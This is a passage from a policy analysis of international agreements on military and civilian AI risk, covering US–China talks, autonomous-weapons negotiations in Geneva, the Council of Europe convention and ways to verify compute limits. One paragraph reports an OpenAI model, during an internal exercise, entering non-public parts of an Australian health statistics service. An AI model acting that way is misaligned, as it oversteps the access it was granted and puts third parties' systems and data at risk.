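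One likely reason is that the resolution covered the whole network, and armed forces want AI in parts of it, for example to sort sensor data faster than analysts can. Another is that states without nuclear weapons led the effort, and nuclear powers often oppose attempts by other countries to set terms for their arsenals. Neither reason implies that the United States wants a machine to make the launch decision. But both suggest that the shared danger has produced agreement only on a narrow point that the nuclear powers chose for themselves.

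### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They signed no new deals at the first meeting, in Beijing, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). But CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", and doubted they would happen if China were ahead. He also expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

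Bessent's explanation fits the argument from fear less well than the theory that strong states use arms control to protect their advantage. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan from a position of strength, and the Soviet Union refused it partly for that reason. But Bessent was speaking on American television, where a lead over China makes talks easier to defend. In the same interview he described a sudden jump in the abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software. This suggests he also had a danger in mind, but attacks on banks would probably do bounded harm.

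Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so economic officials were leading talks on a security problem.

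Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published the commitments afterwards in separate statements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's version, which is nearly identical but has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI".

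"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses the term for AI in general. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the United States and China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government didn't use it in its own announcement. This difference does no harm in a dialogue, but a treaty would have to define what it covers.

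The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting goes a little further than the American one. In it, the two countries are to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", and "AI must be kept under human control". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### How the incident channel might work

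The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

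In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model from the American company OpenAI got into parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. It's unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about this kind of incident, which affected a third country and did little damage. The company would also probably know about such an incident before the government did.

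Suppose a similar model had entered a Chinese military network. A quick message from Washington that the intrusion was an accident might stop China from retaliating. But an American government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. China would have more reason to believe it if the United States handed over the model's records, but those records would also show China how the model got in. Even an alert system can therefore involve the transparency–security trade-off on a small scale.

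A government may also prefer to hide an accident, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. An AI developer's government could face a similar choice if reporting an accident would reveal a secret military project.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not publicly listed either subject. The next round was due that month, but a week later the governments had still not announced a date. Neither government appears to have confirmed since then that a separate round took place, although Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

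### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC the day after the meeting. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it: people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without involving a human.

These versions of the promise would be very different rules. The first, taken literally, would cover a drone choosing a single target. The third would allow that as long as a person had ordered the operation, so a general could send ten thousand autonomous drones across a border without breaking it.

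The official Chinese account doesn't make clear which version the leaders agreed to. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions or attribute any statement about AI to Trump. The White House doesn't appear to have published a text either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

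| Date | Governments | What people are to control | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Everything critical to informing and carrying out nuclear use | A joint paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence in both readouts |
| September 2026 | United States, China | AI in general | The Chinese readout |
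| November 2026 | United States, China | Major military operations, and possibly all military decisions | A US official's interview |

US–China commitments have widened since 2024, but they have become less precise, and the two governments no longer publish the same wording. The Shenzhen understanding also fits poorly with the claim that states accept AI limits only in catastrophic domains. If Bessent described it correctly, two rivals have accepted a limit that covers wars that would destroy neither country. The claim could still account for a limit on a war over Taiwan, because any major operation by one nuclear power against another might escalate. But an American attack on a country without nuclear weapons is much less likely to escalate, and the understanding, as he described it, does not distinguish between the two cases.

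A better defence is that governments give up little by making the promise. No government is known to be planning to let a machine start a major operation, and Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called America's lead in AI its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips a few days earlier.

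### Confidence-building or arms control?

In an article published two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Erica Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control because they would neither restrain AI development in either country nor change the balance between them, and because they have no means of enforcement or verification.

In her view, both governments face a trade-off because they expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command but worry about what it could do to decisions on nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Measures that guard against accidents but let the two governments keep racing serve both aims.

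Lonergan's classification matters for testing the claim because a warning channel is little evidence of whether two rivals would give up a capability they wanted. They may set one up because they fear accidents. By her standard, the US and China had agreed to no arms control on catastrophic AI risk as of September 2026.

The Shenzhen understanding fits her category less well. A promise never to launch a major operation without human involvement would limit how states may use a technology, as some arms control does. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because an attack ordered by a machine looks the same from outside as one ordered by a general. The understanding is best described as a political commitment, and a weak one as long as the governments publish no common text.

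Lonergan adds that China worries that AI threatens the regime and the Communist Party as well as international security. Governments that call for AI to stay under human control may therefore fear different things. When Chinese officials use the phrase, they may be thinking partly of chatbots that spread forbidden ideas.

### The AI summits

Governments have also discussed catastrophic risks from civilian AI at a series of summits. At the first, in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and promised to cooperate on research into the risks, but they agreed to no limits on what anyone could build.

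At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU described in more detail the severe risks that a model might pose by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for when risks would be unacceptable without further safeguards. China took part but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

Sixteen AI companies, including one from China, made a stronger promise in Seoul than any government did. Each promised to set risk thresholds and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Keeping this promise could be expensive, since a company might have to abandon a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body can enforce them.

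The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that said very little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on development and access.

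AI became far more capable between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, yet governments said less about catastrophe. If the size of the danger drove agreement, they should have said more. The claim could still hold if agreement depends on how much leaders fear the danger, since their fear may have faded when no disaster followed. Changes of government explain the shift at least as well. Rishi Sunak, who had made catastrophic risk the subject of the Bletchley summit, lost office in July 2024, and Trump replaced Biden the following January.

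Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster is another part of the explanation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players cooperated when they knew exactly where the threshold was and mostly failed to when they didn't. The Seoul signatories set out to identify a threshold for AI, but they had no agreed way to measure how close a model was to it.

The only international treaty written specifically about AI aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to prevent catastrophes. The treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence.

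### The call for red lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories, none of them governments, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement.

The call's examples included catastrophic harms, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, and bounded ones, such as mass surveillance and AI that passes itself off as a person. This range brought in supporters with different worries. A treaty on the whole list would be much harder to negotiate, because some governments want to use AI for surveillance, while none openly wants it to launch nuclear weapons.

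The American government rejected this approach within days. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not negotiated the agreement requested in the call.

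### Can cheap promises lead to costlier ones?

Critics of the Biden–Xi sentence said the leaders had only agreed not to do something they would never have done. The same criticism applies to most later commitments. Defenders usually reply that rivals have to start somewhere, and that small steps can build the habits and contacts they need for larger ones.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Cold War Europe. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which they agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. This commitment was easy to meet and not legally binding. In 1986, in Stockholm, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period. They also agreed that they could inspect one another's exercises and that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987,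 four months before the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which provided for much more intrusive inspections. A treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe followed in 1990.

This sequence fits the reply, but it doesn't prove that the early steps caused the later ones. The states made little progress for ten years after Helsinki, and the breakthrough in Stockholm came under Gorbachev, who was changing Soviet policy on inspections anyway. The early promises probably gave him a framework to use, which is a smaller role than preparing the way for disarmament. Ten years is also a long time to wait for limits on AI.

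The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. If China treats the AI incident channel the same way, the channel could fail during the crisis it was meant for.

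States can also write their international promises into domestic law. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A later Congress can change this, but an official who wanted to automate part of the launch process would now have to explain how the plan fitted the policy. The law came after the 2022 statement and the Biden–Xi sentence, although Congress might well have passed it without them.

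States may instead use easy promises as a substitute for harder ones. Trump accepted the Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent's account is right, on the same trip where he rejected global regulation. In September he had agreed to the incident channel while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He could present both meetings as progress on safety without slowing any American company. Fearon's bargaining theory predicts this kind of vague agreement when states don't expect to enforce a real one.

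The next steps should show which view is closer to the truth. Naming the officials who would answer the channel would be almost no concession. Agreeing on a list of incidents that each side must report would be a larger one, because both would have to admit embarrassing failures. Sharing methods for testing dangerous models would be larger again, since a good test for whether a model can help make a weapon reveals something about how to make one. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

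### Is the nuclear danger overstated?

Some analysts think governments are guarding against the wrong danger, and a similar argument appears in the AI Frontiers commentary on the Biden–Xi sentence. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision to themselves, because a machine that could fire without them would threaten their power as well as their country. They also don't need a machine's speed if some of their missiles are on submarines that can survive a first strike, because they can wait to find out whether an attack is real.

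On this view, the agreements do not prevent war from starting in more familiar ways, such as a crisis over Taiwan in which each side misjudges the other.

The argument is convincing about the decision to launch, with the possible exception of Russia's Perimeter, but much less convincing about the information that reaches a leader beforehand. In November 1979, American warning centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Officers checked other sensors, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert.

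People caught both errors partly because they knew the computers made mistakes and had independent evidence to compare with the computers' output. An AI system that had been right for years might get less scrutiny, and if it combined all the sensor data itself, officers might have no separate evidence to check it against. Lonergan also writes that bringing AI into the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates new risks even if neither fully hands over control of the weapons.

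If the danger lies in the information that leaders rely on, the Biden–Xi sentence covers the wrong part of the process. The 2022 statement covers that information, but China and Russia haven't joined it.

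## What states have agreed about bounded AI harms

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other military use of AI. They hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they banned blinding lasers in 1995. After thirteen years they have no binding rules on autonomous weapons and haven't decided whether to write any.

### Thirteen years of mandates

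The CCW's members took up the subject of lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every member and works by consensus. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people stay responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever machines they use.

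The members give the group a new mandate every few years, but the wording has changed slowly, as the records of the 2021 mandate (UN, 2022) and the 2023 mandate (UN, 2025) show.

| Agreed in | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the emerging technology |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
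| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2026 result goes somewhat further than the earlier ones because the aim has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument". But the verb is the same as in 2021, and the members have never told the group to negotiate. They have also spent little time on the subject. Their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

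The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that critics of similar American wording say it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. If the draft's definition also covers them, a ban on everything that fits it would prohibit weapons that armies have used for decades. According to Reuters (2026), states have discussed banning systems that don't comply with existing international law and regulating others.

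In August 2026 the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, urged states to keep the draft's definition and its four paragraphs of prohibitions. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" but also counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

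The members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. A coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

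Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. After that, the text got weaker in almost every new draft. Løvold followed the drafts through the week.

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
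| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
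| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

According to Løvold, the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text until Friday. During the night, states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions themselves, hoping to win those two countries' support. The last changes were for Russia alone, which reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

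Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for new law, so this is one side's view of closed meetings. But Jurist also names the United States and Russia as the main opponents, and other reports agree that Russia led the resistance on the final night.

The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will then decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could take part in drafting for two years and still stop the result from becoming law. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That is defensible compared with the 2023 mandate, but not with what most members asked for.

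### The case against binding rules, and the case for them

American diplomats have made the same three arguments for years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026):

- The laws of war already require human judgement where it matters, in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian deaths against military gain and taking precautions.
- A fixed standard of control would weaken armed forces against enemies that ignore it.
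- Commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon are accountable for it already.

The United States also doubts that any single standard could fit every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may have to fire faster than a person can think, while a drone circling over a city leaves time for a person to decide. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An earlier statement to Breaking Defense (2023) said that a treaty could stop the countries that obey it from using technology that might save lives.

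The point about a single standard is a good one, but it supports having different rules for different weapons, which the draft's mixture of bans and restrictions already allows. The first two arguments also conflict. If existing law already requires enough human judgement, writing that requirement into a protocol should place very little burden on a law-abiding army, yet the second argument assumes the burden would be heavy.

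Events in Gaza are evidence against relying on human judgement alone. The Lieber Institute article cites reports that Israeli officers reviewed some targets for about twenty seconds each, after an AI system called Lavender had suggested tens of thousands. An army could call that human judgement. Israel's rules differ from American ones, but the case shows how little a flexible standard may require when there are more targets than people can examine.

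Russia also says existing law is enough. In a 2024 paper described by Jurist, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has relied on procedural objections as much as on arguments about weapons.

Most governments at the conference answered that the laws of war were never designed for targeting decisions made by machines. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, went further, telling NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection would apply even to a weapon that killed one person and never made a mistake. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people can't understand or predict.

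None of these supporters needs to believe that autonomous weapons could destroy a state. Their closest argument to saying that every state stands to lose is that the weapons can spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them. A great power might then be attacked with technology it had helped to make cheap. So far this risk hasn't changed American or Russian policy, perhaps because a treaty among governments would do little to stop criminals.

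### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show more clearly what governments say they want. The Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed it, and China and Israel were among the states that abstained, according to Computer Weekly.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
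|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the later results in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and counted 163 states in favour in 2026. The full Assembly, which votes again on resolutions the committee adopts, passed the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3.

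These resolutions recommend talks and are not binding, so support for them exceeds support for a treaty. Halfway through the Geneva conference, the same coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Some governments may also have backed negotiations because they expected Russia to block them.

The United States has hardened its position. It voted for a related resolution on military AI in general in 2024, then against it in 2025, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It said the text could lead towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A new president had taken office between the two votes, while the weapons and their dangers had changed little.

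Two votes in the same committee in autumn 2025 go against the claim that states agree more readily about catastrophic harm. The resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed by 115 votes to 8, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The resolution on autonomous weapons had 41 more supporters and fewer opponents. Alliances probably explain much of the gap, since countries that rely on American nuclear protection are reluctant to vote for rules that the United States rejects.

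### The declaration and summits on military AI

The United States has preferred political commitments that it writes itself. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments promise to review new systems for compliance with the law, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test the systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

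Breaking Defense notes that the declaration draws on Pentagon policies, so the United States promised little beyond what it already required of itself. Other countries may have had to change more. The version that other countries endorsed that November kept the commitments about ordinary military uses but dropped the only one about catastrophic harm, a promise of human control over nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. A likely reason is that this promise meant little to the many countries without nuclear weapons that the United States was trying to recruit.

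The Hague meeting was also the first in a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| La Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The first result was a general call for responsible use. The second, the Seoul document, was more practical and included human control over nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later agreed with Biden on a narrower sentence about nuclear use. China may have disliked the rest of the Seoul document, or preferred to make the promise to an equal rather than join a text drafted by American allies.

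In La Coruña, governments considered 20 principles that were not legally binding, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Some delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe for how few governments signed.

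The decline fits better with the rising military value of AI than with the scale of the harm, which was bounded at all three summits. Between the first summit and the third, armies in Ukraine and elsewhere learned how much they could do with cheap drones and software that finds targets. Accepting the principles, which had meant giving up little in 2023, began to look like a larger sacrifice.

### Geneva and Shenzhen in the same week

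Trump, Xi and Putin were together in Shenzhen on 19 November while their diplomats argued in Geneva. The next day Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi that nobody should launch a major military operation without involving a human. The United States was arguing for voluntary guidelines in Geneva, and within hours Russia had forced the word "negotiate" out of the text.

The two events don't differ cleanly in scale of harm, because the understanding, as Bessent described it, also covers wars that would threaten neither the United States nor China. The US position on "human control" is better evidence for the claim. The United States accepted the phrase in 2022 and 2024 for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy the country, but refused it in Geneva in March 2026 for other weapons, where a mistake would mostly kill other people.

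The phrase would also have restricted it much more in Geneva. States give up almost nothing by requiring a human order to start a war, but requiring a person to control each attack would remove one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons, which can keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator or when targets arrive too fast for a person to respond. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems that use AI for targeting, coordination or decisions. Armed forces had deployed 14 of them by 2024, including eight made by American and Russian developers. The list gives examples and isn't a full count, and people still approve the strikes in many of these systems, but it shows that the two countries that resisted hardest in Geneva have invested a lot in this technology.

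Military value doesn't explain every state's position. France, Germany and Sweden have large arms industries, yet they supported a paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 governments working from the draft text. Finland also supported it, four months after giving notice that it would leave the mine treaty, though Poland and the Baltic states did not support the paper. Finland may think it can accept rules on autonomous weapons if they also bind Russia, unlike the mine treaty, which Russia never joined.

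The consensus rule let the United States and Russia block a mandate that about a hundred states wanted, but it doesn't explain why they refused. Both have also opposed General Assembly resolutions on military AI, which they couldn't block, and states agreed to the laser ban under the same consensus rule. Supporters of a mandate also have ways around the rule. A majority of the CCW's 128 members, or 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. Adopting a protocol there might still require consensus, but supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for mines. They have held back partly because a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the countries that make the weapons.

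Vagueness probably did as much to make the Shenzhen understanding possible as how little states gave up by agreeing to it. Nobody has defined "major", whereas the Geneva diplomats spent a week on a few words because they were writing something that might one day bind them. China's position shows how much depends on definitions. In papers for the CCW, it has called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they combine several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they learn to exceed what people expected of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most of the systems that armies use or will soon have.

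Military value and vagueness together explain most of the difference between the two events, and the scale of the harm may also contribute. The experts' work in 2027 could help separate these factors. If a delegation proposed the Shenzhen sentence as a binding rule, the United States could accept it without giving up any weapon it is known to want. Acceptance would suggest that military value was the obstacle in November, while refusal would suggest that the United States objects to being bound at all.

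### A binding treaty on rights

The main counterexample to the claim is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, but negotiators from the United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-member countries also helped to write the convention. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

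The harms it addresses are bounded. They include software that discriminates against applicants for a job or a benefit, violates their privacy, or helps someone interfere in an election. A country that joins must:

- keep its use of AI consistent with human rights throughout a system's life, and protect elections and courts from it;
- assess the risks of AI systems and act to reduce them;
- keep enough information about important systems for people to challenge decisions that affect them;
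- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban;
- set up independent oversight at home and report regularly to the other members.

These duties legally bind only the countries that ratify the convention, and only once it is in force. It enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. No country ratified it in the first year. Until a signatory ratifies, its only obligation is not to defeat the convention's purpose.

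The convention exempts most of what governments would find hard to give up. It doesn't cover national defence at all. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on an AI system is mostly exempt until somebody uses the system or tests it in a way that could affect people's rights. Governments must apply the convention's duties to their own agencies but can choose other ways of dealing with private companies, an option that the United States pressed for during the negotiations. The convention doesn't itself prohibit any use of AI, and it has no inspectors or court.

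The remaining obligations still limit governments. Police forces value software that recognises faces or predicts crime, and welfare agencies save money by automating decisions. A government that has to document these systems, assess them and let people contest the results gives up some speed and discretion. Members of the European Union give up the least, because the EU's own AI law already requires much of this and also exempts military uses.

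Governments have therefore written a binding AI treaty about bounded harms and none about catastrophic ones, which refutes the claim in its strict form. It weakens the comparative version less, because the signatories aren't restraining rivals. If Norway breaks its promise, Canada is no less safe, since the people harmed would mostly be Norway's own. Neither country needs to inspect the other's secrets, and neither gains a military advantage by cheating. The negotiators left out national defence, the one area where all of those problems would have arisen.

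## Technical evidence: could limits on AI be checked?

A government that accepted a burdensome limit on AI would want to know whether its rivals were complying. Most research on verification starts with the specialised chips used to train AI, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. A developer trains a frontier model by running thousands of these chips for months. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy and hide, and anyone with a copy can use it.

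Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), most proposed agreements use the operation count as a first filter for dangerous models, because more training computation tends to produce a more capable model.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm both that a state is using its declared chips as it claims and that it has no large stock of undeclared ones. A state that cheats will choose whichever violation is easier to hide, so strict monitoring of declared sites achieves little if that state can build a secret one.

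### Finding the chips

Chip factories are the easiest place to start checking. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would allow inspectors to register every new chip and track it from the factory to a data centre. A violation would show up as a gap between the chips that left the factory and those that reached a registered site. A state might hide the gap by smuggling chips or reporting working ones as scrap. It could also try to build a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for now.

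Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres in its catalogue hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so a tenth of the missing million could be enough if one owner gathered them.

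Cooling equipment and electricity use may reveal an undeclared data centre. Its visibility depends on its size, which researchers often express in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
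| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government could disguise a site's cooling and power supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

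A rival may know where a military site is but have no right to enter it. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include the chips at these sites in any tracking scheme. Even a state that kept to the limits would then be unable to prove that it had.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can look for traces of enriched uranium at a nuclear plant, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical trace separating permitted from prohibited computation at an AI data centre. The same chips can answer customers' questions, simulate the climate or train a banned model. A developer might disguise a prohibited run as ordinary customer use, or split it into several runs that each appear to be below the cap.

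Inspectors could check a limit by accounting for all the computing at a site. The operator keeps a log of every job, and inspectors re-run a random sample to see whether they get the same results. If the log is accurate, they can work out whether enough chip time is left over for a violation.

A power meter could help check limits on AI because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and found that the choice of number format alone could change it by a factor of 13.5. An operator can therefore do its declared work efficiently and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

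Suppose the declared work fills 42% of the chip's time. The operator could use the remaining 58% for hidden work in a simpler format that runs twice as fast. The hidden operations would then total 1.16 times what the chip could perform in the entire period in the declared format. In the worst case, the meter reading would not reveal the hidden work.

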